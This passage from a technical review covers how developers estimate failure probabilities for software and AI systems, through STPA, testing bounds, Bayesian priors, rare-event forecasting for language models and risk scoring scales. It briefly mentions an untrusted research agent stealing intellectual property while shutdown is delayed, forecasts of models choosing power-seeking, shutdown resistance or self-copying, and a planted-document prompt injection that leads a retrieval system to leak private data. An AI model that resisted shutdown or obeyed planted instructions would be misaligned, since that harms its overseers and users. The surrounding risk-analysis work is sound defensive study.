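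A developer who labels a component "level 4" may have followed all the recommended methods and still have no evidence for the failure probability assigned to that level. Justifying that probability from the methods alone would require failure records showing that software built at stricter levels reliably fails less often, and by how much. Even then, results from conventional code might not apply to trained models.

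### Likelihood as the strength of controls

Leveson proposes a different substitute. Risk assessors would still chart severity against likelihood, but they would judge likelihood by how strongly the design can control the causes of each hazard. She intends this for early development, when engineers decide where to put their effort but don't yet have a detailed design.

The assessors first need a list of causes, and Leveson gets it from STPA, which the MammoBot team also used. The technique treats an accident as a failure of control. It has four steps:

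1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and components give commands, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out the scenarios in which this could happen.

In the dose assistant's case, one command is the pharmacist's approval. It would be unsafe if the pharmacist approved a lethal draft, or approved a safe one so late that a nurse had already guessed the dose. It would also be unsafe if an approval stayed valid after the patient's kidneys had got worse. In one possible scenario for the first case, the pharmacist's screen shows the drug and the dose but not the patient's weight. The software, the screen and the pharmacist could all be working as intended.

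Leveson then suggests ranking each cause by the strongest control available. The examples in the right-hand column apply her scale to the dose assistant:

| Rank | Strongest available control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The design eliminates the cause, with high assurance | The assistant cannot handle the drug at all |
| 2 | The design makes the cause rarer or controls it | Software limits the dose in each draft |
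| 3 | The design or operating procedures detect the cause and limit its effects | A pharmacist checks every draft |
| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | Nurses learn to question unusual doses |

The order is close to the standard order of preference for safeguards. Leveson accepts that the scale may be too simple, and that assessors may want to score how well each control works or give credit for combinations. She also acknowledges that the scale assumes stronger controls make the hazard less likely. She still considers this safer than assuming that old hardware failure rates will apply to a new system, or inventing probabilities for everything else.

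Her group had already used the idea at NASA, the US space agency, to compare designs for crewed space exploration. The missions and much of the technology were new, so there was no useful accident record. Instead, experts rated how effective the possible safeguards were on a scale of 1 to 4, along with their cost and difficulty. A program combined these ratings with severity and ranked hundreds of designs. Comparing designs is probably the best use for such a scale. NASA needed to know which designs were safer, and it could find that out, at least roughly, without knowing how often any of them would kill someone.

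### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

Leveson supports her case with two military projects in which she and her colleagues carried out an STPA and compared it with the official risk assessment. The first was an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of flight information on the crew's displays as catastrophic but improbable. The only safeguards it covered were duplicate hardware and a high level of rigour in software development. On the standard military chart, a catastrophic hazard is a "high" risk if it is frequent and a "medium" one if it is improbable, so the risk level depended heavily on the probability rating. Duplicate hardware helps when parts wear out, but not when there is a design error, because both copies will contain it.

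STPA produced realistic scenarios for every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. It also found dangers that arise when nothing breaks. For instance, the official assessment covered damage to the auxiliary power unit, which the helicopter needs to keep its blades free of ice if a main generator fails. STPA added the case where the unit works but the crew doesn't switch it on. It also covered a combination of communication losses that was missing from the official chart and had led to an accident in 1994, when American F-15 fighters shot down Black Hawks by mistake.

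The second project was a naval vessel with a software-controlled positioning system. The operators relied on the official assessment and ignored the STPA. Within two months of entering service, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine and caused extensive damage. According to Leveson, the cause sounds like one of the scenarios that the STPA had identified.

These are Leveson's own cases, and she describes the evidence as anecdotal. The naval case is more impressive because the analysis came before the accident. But she says only that the scenario "sounds like" the accident, and she doesn't report how many other scenarios the analysis produced, which matters because a long enough list will include most accidents. The 1994 shooting is weaker evidence because the analysts were working long afterward and knew what had happened.

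The cases also test only part of the proposal. They suggest that STPA finds dangers that an analysis of broken parts will miss, and that an official rating of "improbable" can be badly wrong. They don't test the four-point scale, which would require ranking the controls on many systems in advance, then checking whether hazards with stronger controls caused fewer accidents.

### A matrix built from mitigation scores

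Two of Leveson's students at MIT, Gregorian and Yoo (2021), took the idea further in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*. They wanted a version that would fit the military's existing risk chart. They argue that early probability estimates can be wildly wrong, citing the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 airliner. Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries caught fire in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

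Their method gives 3 points for a safeguard that makes the cause rarer through design, 2 for one that detects the problem and triggers a response, and 1 for training and procedures. Assessors count each type only once, so two design changes still earn 3 points. The total runs from 0 to 6, with a separate category for hazards that the safeguards eliminate. Gregorian and Yoo then match the totals to the military standard's probability terms to comply with it. A score of 0 becomes "frequent", 1 "probable", 2 or 3 "occasional", 4 or 5 "remote", and 6 "improbable".

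The last step is the hardest to defend. In the military standard, "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Imagine that the dose assistant's company limits the dose in software, has a pharmacist check every draft, and trains the nurses. It scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so a fatal overdose is "improbable". Now suppose that one draft in a thousand is lethal, the software limit stops half of these, the pharmacist catches 95% of the rest, and the nurses catch half of what remains. If the checks are independent, the share of drafts that lead to a lethal dose is

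0.001 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0000125

or 12.5 in a million. If the pharmacist catches only 10%, it is 225 in a million. The company scores 6 in both cases. Gregorian and Yoo would prefer to use the scores without the probability terms, and they added the terms partly because some organisations would not give up probability. Without the terms, though, the score no longer indicates whether a risk is below a numerical limit.

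They tried the method on a hypothetical military helicopter. One hazard was that the aircraft might receive inadequate control inputs while flying without a crew. They proposed remote control, autonomous flight and better training, which together scored 4, or "remote". They also estimated the severity after each safeguard and averaged the results, which lowered it from catastrophic to marginal. On the military chart, this takes the hazard from "high" to "medium". But the average doesn't show that a crash would be as bad as before if all three safeguards failed.

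To keep the helicopter out of forbidden airspace, Gregorian and Yoo proposed a navigation system that shows the operator the helicopter's position and gives a warning if the helicopter breaches a safety limit. They scored the hazard as eliminated, but by their own definitions a warning that a person must act on should earn 2 points. The military standard also explicitly rules out using warnings or training to classify a hazard as eliminated. In all, they scored 30 of 67 accident scenarios as eliminated, assuming the developer would adopt every recommended safeguard.

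The helicopter is hypothetical, so it has no accident record to check these scores against. Gregorian and Yoo also say they could not compare their results with a conventional risk assessment, and they recommend trying the method on a real programme. Their thesis shows that people can apply the method, but it gives no reason to believe that a hazard scoring 6 happens less often than one scoring 4.

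### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, used STPA to look for hazards in an advanced AI system without turning the results into likelihoods. The analysis covered a hypothetical AI company that uses a capable AI agent for internal research but doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The loss to prevent was theft of the company's intellectual property. The scenario came from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

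Mylius mapped the people, software and AI models that were supposed to keep the agent under control, then asked how each of their commands could become unsafe. Some of the resulting scenarios were technical, such as a safety function with a bug that nobody had tested for. Others were human or organisational. Staff might spot a problem but delay shutting the agent down because managers wanted the work finished, or a reviewer might trust output they should have questioned. Several of these causes were not explicit in the original sketch, although it was not meant to be exhaustive.

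Like the MammoBot analysis, this gives an early-stage developer specific weaknesses to fix. A company that found the shutdown problem could let its security staff stop the agent without asking the research managers. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mutuel reports that STPA also revealed missing interfaces in work on future Army aircraft, but considers STPA only part of a solution for AI.

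Mylius gives no likelihoods and argues that expert judgement may suit frontier AI better than numbers, because the data are sparse and some events have no precedent. He leaves open whether other systematic methods would have found the same problems, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. His analysis would help a company decide what to fix before release, but not whether the risk was low enough after it had fixed everything on the list.

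### From a strong safeguard to a rate

A safeguard can support a numerical estimate if someone measures how well it works. If R is the share of drafts that reach a patient with a lethal dose, E is the share of drafts that are lethal to begin with, and m is the share of lethal drafts that the safeguards miss, then

R = E × m

In the earlier test with planted errors, pharmacists missed 5%, so m is about 0.05 if real errors are as easy to spot. That is much more useful than a rank of 3 or a score of 2. But if the company knows nothing about E and has to set it to 1, it can claim only that at most 5% of drafts will reach a patient with a lethal dose, which no hospital would accept.

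The company could add more checks. If each missed 5% and they were all independent, it would need five of them to get below one in a million. But they probably would not be independent, since a dose that looks right to one pharmacist will often look right to the next. The company would do better to find out how often the assistant drafts a lethal dose. If testing could show that this happened in fewer than one draft in ten thousand, a single pharmacist would bring the limit down to five in a million.

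## How far can testing bound an unknown probability?

To rely on a single pharmacist in the way just described, the company would need evidence that fewer than one in ten thousand of the dose assistant's drafts contain a lethal dose. If it runs enough tests and sees no lethal dose, it can rule out any rate above a chosen limit, at a stated level of confidence, without knowing the true rate.

### The bound from a clean run

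Let p be the unknown probability that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent, the probability that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

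p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support an upper limit of about three in a thousand on the probability of failure, at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the limit rises to about 4.6 in a thousand, as Ladkin and Littlewood show in their tables for safety software.

A single failure doesn't ruin the test, but it makes the test longer. The company now needs the probability of seeing at most one failure:

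(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 4.74/n. The number of trials needed for three limits is as follows:

| Limit on p | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,600 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 46,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million |

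The 95% means that if p were above the limit, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that p is below the limit.

The company also has to decide on the number of trials before it starts. Suppose the assistant fails once in a thousand drafts, and after every failure the company makes a small fix that achieves nothing, resets the counter and tries again for 2,995 clean drafts. Each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, so over ten attempts the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start again from zero.

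### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble repeated tosses of the same coin. The developer has to show that they do, which is harder than doing the arithmetic.

The test inputs must match the system's operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an exact match, because a single missing input can invalidate the result. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The maintainer's records leave that mode out, so a customer whose data occasionally contain the combination will see failures that don't appear in the records. The dose assistant might always get one rare drug wrong. If that drug makes up one in 10,000 of a hospital's prescriptions, a test of 2,995 prescriptions has a 74% chance of missing it. The limit of one failure in a thousand would hold for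 that hospital, but not for a ward where one prescription in 20 is for the drug.

Some relevant conditions may not look like inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a company has the assistant draft each of 300 prescriptions ten times, for 3,000 drafts in total. If the errors depend mostly on the prescription, the company has learned little more than it would from 300 trials, and the limit is closer to one in a hundred than one in a thousand. Answers within a conversation aren't independent either, because each depends on what came before. Ladkin and Littlewood handle software with a memory by treating everything between one reset and the next as a single input. For a chatbot,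 that would make a whole conversation one trial.

Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence between trials can change the results a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this by building doubt about independence into the reliability claim, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) takes a similar approach. The developer still has to say how strongly the trials might be related.

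A limit of 3/n requires a person or program to recognise every failure. If the checker notices only a share s of them, a clean record supports a limit of 3/(n × s), so missing half the lethal doses doubles the limit. Developers of language models often use another language model as the judge, since people can't read millions of answers, and such judges make mistakes. Even a careful human may be unable to tell whether a failure would have occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If the car then stays safe, nobody knows whether it needed to brake, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, once a pharmacist has corrected a dose, nobody finds out what the original would have done to the patient.

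The limit also applies only to the model that was tested. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that only a new test can measure the effect of retraining. A company that updates its model every week would need 2,995 new clean trials every week to keep its limit of one in a thousand.

Finally, nobody must be trying to make the system fail. As Nessler and colleagues point out, a test on randomly chosen prompts cannot predict how well a chatbot will resist deliberate attacks. Suppose ordinary requests fail at most once in a thousand, but attackers succeed half the time. If 1% of users are attackers, the overall limit is

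0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

which is six times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the attackers. *SCARCE* (2026) takes this approach to estimating how often a language model will break its safety policy, with the share of hostile users as an adjustable number. The developer has to supply that number, and ordinary testing cannot reveal it.

### Testing in a defined domain

Nessler and colleagues, writing while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, thought the draft demanded a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They proposed precisely defining the domain where a system will be used, setting minimum performance requirements, and testing the system on independent random samples from that domain.

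Nobody can write down a formula for the probability of every possible input, so engineers define the domain by describing how to collect one random sample. For the dose assistant, the description might be to choose a general hospital in the EU at random, then a random adult inpatient there, then that patient's next prescription. Two engineers who read it should sample from the same population. The description also shows which cases the test does not cover, such as prescriptions for children.

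Nessler and colleagues derive the performance requirements from the risk analysis. The analyst works out how unlikely a failure has to be, rather than estimating how likely it is as in ordinary risk management, and the model is then tested against that target. This suits a developer with no failure records, who can set a target before knowing anything about the true rate.

Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets, even carefully chosen ones. If a company must pass a known set of questions to sell its product, information about those questions will eventually get into the training, perhaps only through what the engineers remember. The company should therefore draw new samples after it has finished training. This is expensive, but they accept the expense as unavoidable for many applications.

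The proposal works best for products with a narrow use. For general assistants, Nessler and colleagues think a valid test can cover the answers to typical first prompts, but not everything a determined user might get the system to produce later. A test can cover more of the dose assistant's use, provided nurses use it only to draft doses.

Conversations with earlier models give makers of general assistants one good source of realistic inputs. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses them to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so its estimates apply only to the remaining traffic.

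This solves much of the problem of unrealistic inputs, but the sample is still too small to rule out rare failures. Even if all 1.3 million conversations were independent and none contained a particular failure, the upper limit on its rate would be about one in 430,000. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have about 2,300 such failures a day.

### Errors that do unequal harm

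An upper bound on the error rate does not by itself bound the risk, because some errors do far more harm than others. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) reviewed a sample of recent medical papers on programs that sort cases into two classes, such as sick and healthy. Most of the papers reported only how often the program was wrong, without accounting for how each kind of error would affect a patient.

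Haimerl and Reich instead weight each kind of error by its cost, meaning the harm it does. For a screening program, the expected cost per patient is

(share who are sick × share of sick patients missed × cost of a miss) + (share who are healthy × share of healthy patients wrongly flagged × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease. Program A misses 5% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. Program B misses 10% of the sick but wrongly flags only 3% of the healthy. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the totals depend on how much worse a miss is:

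| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 5 | 990 | 1,040 | 5,990 |
| Program B | 10 | 297 | 397 | 10,297 |

Program B makes fewer errors, but it is the more dangerous one if a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. In Haimerl and Reich's analysis, changing the relative severity of the two errors by a factor of ten raised the overall risk by up to 196%. The result therefore depends heavily on a judgement about severity, which testing cannot provide.

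Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026), in *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, extend the method to programs that distinguish several diseases, and try it on chest X-rays. Their score runs from 0 to 1 so that developers can compare models. They also warn that developers often test on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, while in real screening well under 1% may be sick. The error counts from such a test are a poor guide to real use until they are adjusted for the true proportions.

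This also matters for the zero-failure bound. In a random sample of 2,995 patients, only about 30 would have the disease. If the program found all 30, the company could claim only that it misses fewer than about 10% of sick patients. To show that the program misses fewer than one in a thousand, the company would need to test 2,995 sick patients with no misses. The sensible course is to test many more sick patients than a random sample would contain, then weight the results by how common the disease is. Nessler and colleagues allow this oversampling if the developer can justify the mathematics.

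### The limits of testing for very high reliability

For some systems, the required reliability is so high that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it, even if the system never failed. Engineers recognized this problem long before language models existed. Ladkin and Littlewood name two papers from 1993 as the standard references, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli, who titled theirs *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

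The strictest limit in IEC 61508 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show at 95% confidence that software meets this limit, a developer would have to run it for 300 million hours without a failure. That would take about 34,000 years with a single copy, or 34 years with a thousand copies running at once.

Self-driving cars brought new attention to the problem. In the United States, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo, a leading developer, had by then driven just over 20 million miles.

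Language models are easier to test than cars in one way, because a company can run millions of trials in parallel instead of waiting years. Generating the three million drafts needed for a limit of one in a million might be affordable. But if a pharmacist needed a minute to check each draft, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. The company would also need three million realistic prescriptions. In practice, these two requirements are likely to determine how much testing can show.

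### Adding what the developer already believes

The zero-failure bound does not use anything the developer knew before the test. If the developer has good reason to expect a low failure rate, it might need fewer trials. A Bayesian assessor can put this knowledge into the prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. After the test, the assessor can directly state how probable a range of failure rates is, such as a 95% probability that the rate is below one in a thousand.

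Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. People tend to pick one that is mathematically convenient, which adds assumptions they have no evidence for. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring the assessor to state only a partial belief, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

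When the test has no failures, the worst prior turns out to be simple. Call the developer's goal g, the limit it wants to prove L, and the confidence that it has already met the goal c. The worst prior puts all of c exactly at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts everything else just above L. A sceptic can't do better by supposing that the system is terrible, because a terrible system would have failed during the test. The most damaging supposition is that it is only slightly worse than the limit, since that is the hardest case to detect. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than L is at least

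c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n]

Take a goal of one in 10,000 and a limit of one in a thousand. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is:

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary bound required 2,995 tests, so a well-founded prior belief removes the need for most of them, while a weak one increases the number needed. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. If an assessor is 90% confident that a car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it takes 476 million miles.

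Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as expected. They mainly have in mind simple safety mechanisms built from conventional code. The dose assistant's company might be able to justify 90% for a separate program that blocks doses outside a fixed range, but it would struggle to do so for the language model, because there is no long record of similar models that met such a goal. The method also cannot support any limit below the goal without further evidence, however long the test runs.

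A failure during the test greatly increases the number of trials needed. Suppose the company had assumed that no system of this kind could fail less often than once in a million drafts. With 90% prior confidence, one failure raises the number from 830 to about 7,650. The sceptic can suppose that a system that met the goal would be nearly perfect and so very unlikely to fail during the test. On that supposition, the failure is strong evidence that the system misses the goal.

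A prior chosen for convenience can greatly understate how much testing is needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free trials are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst prior that matches them, the number rises to 46,861.

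Their 2026 paper warns that a less informative failure record can lead to a more favourable conclusion, even when assessors are trying to be conservative. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, but some logs record only that it failed. With no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. But after one failure, under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knows which kind occurred can never get back to 95% confidence, while one with the vaguer log can do so after enough clean trials. The dose assistant's company should at least record whether each wrong dose was too high or too low.

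The same approach helps somewhat when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven its 69 million miles and then gets new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170 million, more than the first version needed. An assessor who is only fairly sure that an update did no harm can therefore rely very little on the old results.

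### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

None of this helps much with failures so rare that a developer would never see one before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from smaller tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues measured that chance for each request, rather than recording only whether the model answered. Their approach can show that some requests were much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, even if none did during the test.

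They took the ten requests most likely to get a harmful answer and looked at how quickly that chance rose from common requests to rare ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for floods and other record events, predicts a regular pattern at this end of a distribution. In their version, if Q is the chance of a harmful answer for the worst request in n, then −log(−log Q) rises in a straight line with log n. They can then extend this line to values of n far larger than in the test.

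Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10^−8 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a 10^−2 chance, and the worst in 100,000 will have a 10^−1 chance, or one in ten. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. For most of these tests, they measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the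 same information.

The forecasts of the worst request were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When 900 requests were used to predict 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

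They also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions under different instructions would choose to seek power, protect itself from shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 on questions where the model had never favoured the bad option during the smaller test, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

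These forecasts are useful early warnings, but a poor basis for accepting a risk near a limit. A forecast that may be 50 times too low is little help to a developer who needs to know whether a rate is above or below one in a million. The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

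Measuring the small chances takes many samples when many different answers would count as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in five. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. If it appears 100 times in 500 tries, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 tries. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

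They also showed that testing each request once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Small changes of wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a very poor guide to the next. They could still use estimates for 30% of the requests to predict the worst case among the rest, which they had held back. But they split the rephrased requests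 at random, so most of the held-back ones were probably new wordings of requests already in the 30%. Predicting the effect of a new kind of request would be harder.

Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's internals and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. Other methods published in 2026 relax some of these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and examines how to score such methods when underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates waste effort.

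*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare bad behaviour in stages, using only prompts and the model's answers. The first stage finds the level of bad behaviour that one prompt in ten exceeds. The next generates more prompts like the ones that exceeded it and finds the level that one in ten of these exceeds, and so on. The probability of exceeding the fifth level is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, although no stage measures anything rarer than one in ten. The paper tests the method on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 prompts per estimate.

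Eshra and colleagues measured how often models give answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves, which is more wasteful than dangerous. A program assembled their artificial prompts from words chosen by a mathematical rule, so that the probability of each prompt was known exactly. That makes the results suitable for comparing models, but they caution that the results don't estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Changing the rule also changed the estimates substantially.

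## How do scoring scales turn judgement into likelihood levels?

Even a well-funded test may not show how often a rare harm will happen, and a developer must then rely on what its staff and advisers believe. Scoring scales are the usual way to record these beliefs. An assessor assigns each risk to one of a few ordered levels, and a chart or formula turns the levels into a ranking.

### Words, bands and numbers

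An estimate of likelihood can be qualitative (words), quantitative (a number) or semi-quantitative (ordered levels that each cover a range of numbers). The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints includes examples of a qualitative and a semi-quantitative scale. The qualitative scale has three levels: "high" means the harm is likely to happen several times in the device's lifetime, "medium" a few times, and "low" probably never. The semi-quantitative scale is the set of five bands described earlier, from "frequent" to "improbable".

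The guidance recommends numbers when there are enough data to support them. It favours expert judgement over a highly uncertain figure, with good reason. If someone writes "one in 40,000" in a risk file, other people will copy it into their calculations without the writer's doubts. But assessors may also use words differently. If the dose assistant might poison four patients in its lifetime, one assessor could call that "several" and another "a few". The guidance therefore suggests giving each level a numerical range that doesn't overlap with the others. It recommends at least three levels, and warns that telling more than five apart may take much more data.

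### Matrices and priority numbers

Many companies look up whether a risk is acceptable in a risk matrix, a grid with probability levels along one side and severity levels along the other.

Unlike a severity ranking, a risk matrix can show the effect of a safeguard that makes harm rarer. Pickering writes in *Risk Matrices* that people commonly use matrices this way, re-assessing a risk after adding a control to show that the control works. However, the rating changes only if the improvement moves the risk into a different likelihood band. On the five-band scale, "occasional" runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If a pharmacist's check cuts fatal overdoses from 9 in 100,000 drafts to 2 in 100,000, the risk stays in the same cell, but a much smaller reduction, from 1.1 to 0.9 in 100,000, moves it down to "remote".

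Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a technique for listing the ways each part of a system can fail, often calculate a risk priority number instead. They score severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply:

priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A lethal overdose in a draft might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, and a wrong ward number in the same draft might also score 80, from 2 × 8 × 5. The scale is much coarser than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests, because only 120 different values are possible.

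### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scoring method for general-purpose AI. Probabilistic risk assessment is established in nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimate the probability of each. AI developers usually lack the failure rates needed for this, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask for probability bands instead of exact probabilities. They put the method into a spreadsheet workbook, which was still in early user testing when they described it.

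The assessor starts from a taxonomy that sorts the system's "aspects" into four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. The assessor then imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else held fixed, and asks what harm would become possible. The harm could come from competence, as when a system devises an effective scam, or from incompetence, as when it misjudges how to run a power plant. Deeper versions of the assessment also cover pairs of aspects, because one aspect can make another more dangerous, as when a system with cybersecurity knowledge also has privileged access to a network.

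The taxonomy includes sample hazards, but assessors have to add their own, for instance from catalogues of cyberattacks and AI incidents. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that covering so many hazards makes the analysis of each one shallower, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Next, the assessor traces a path from the aspect to the harm, working forward from the system, backward from the harm, or both. In one example, an AI system looks things up in stored documents, and the relevant aspect is its ability to take in outside documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. During a routine query, the system retrieves the document and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors can also consider how a harm might spread. For example, if many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models,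 those models may all put the same group of patients at a disadvantage.

The assessor then gives the outcome a harm severity level (HSL) from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level (LL) from 0 to 8. The severity levels cover several kinds of harm, including deaths, financial damage, unemployment and environmental damage. The likelihood is the probability of that outcome within a stated period, such as a year. A table converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9:

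| Likelihood | Probability | HSL-1 (1+ deaths) | HSL-2 (20+) | HSL-3 (700+) | HSL-4 (40,000+) | HSL-5 (3.5 million+) | HSL-6 (500 million+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
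| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
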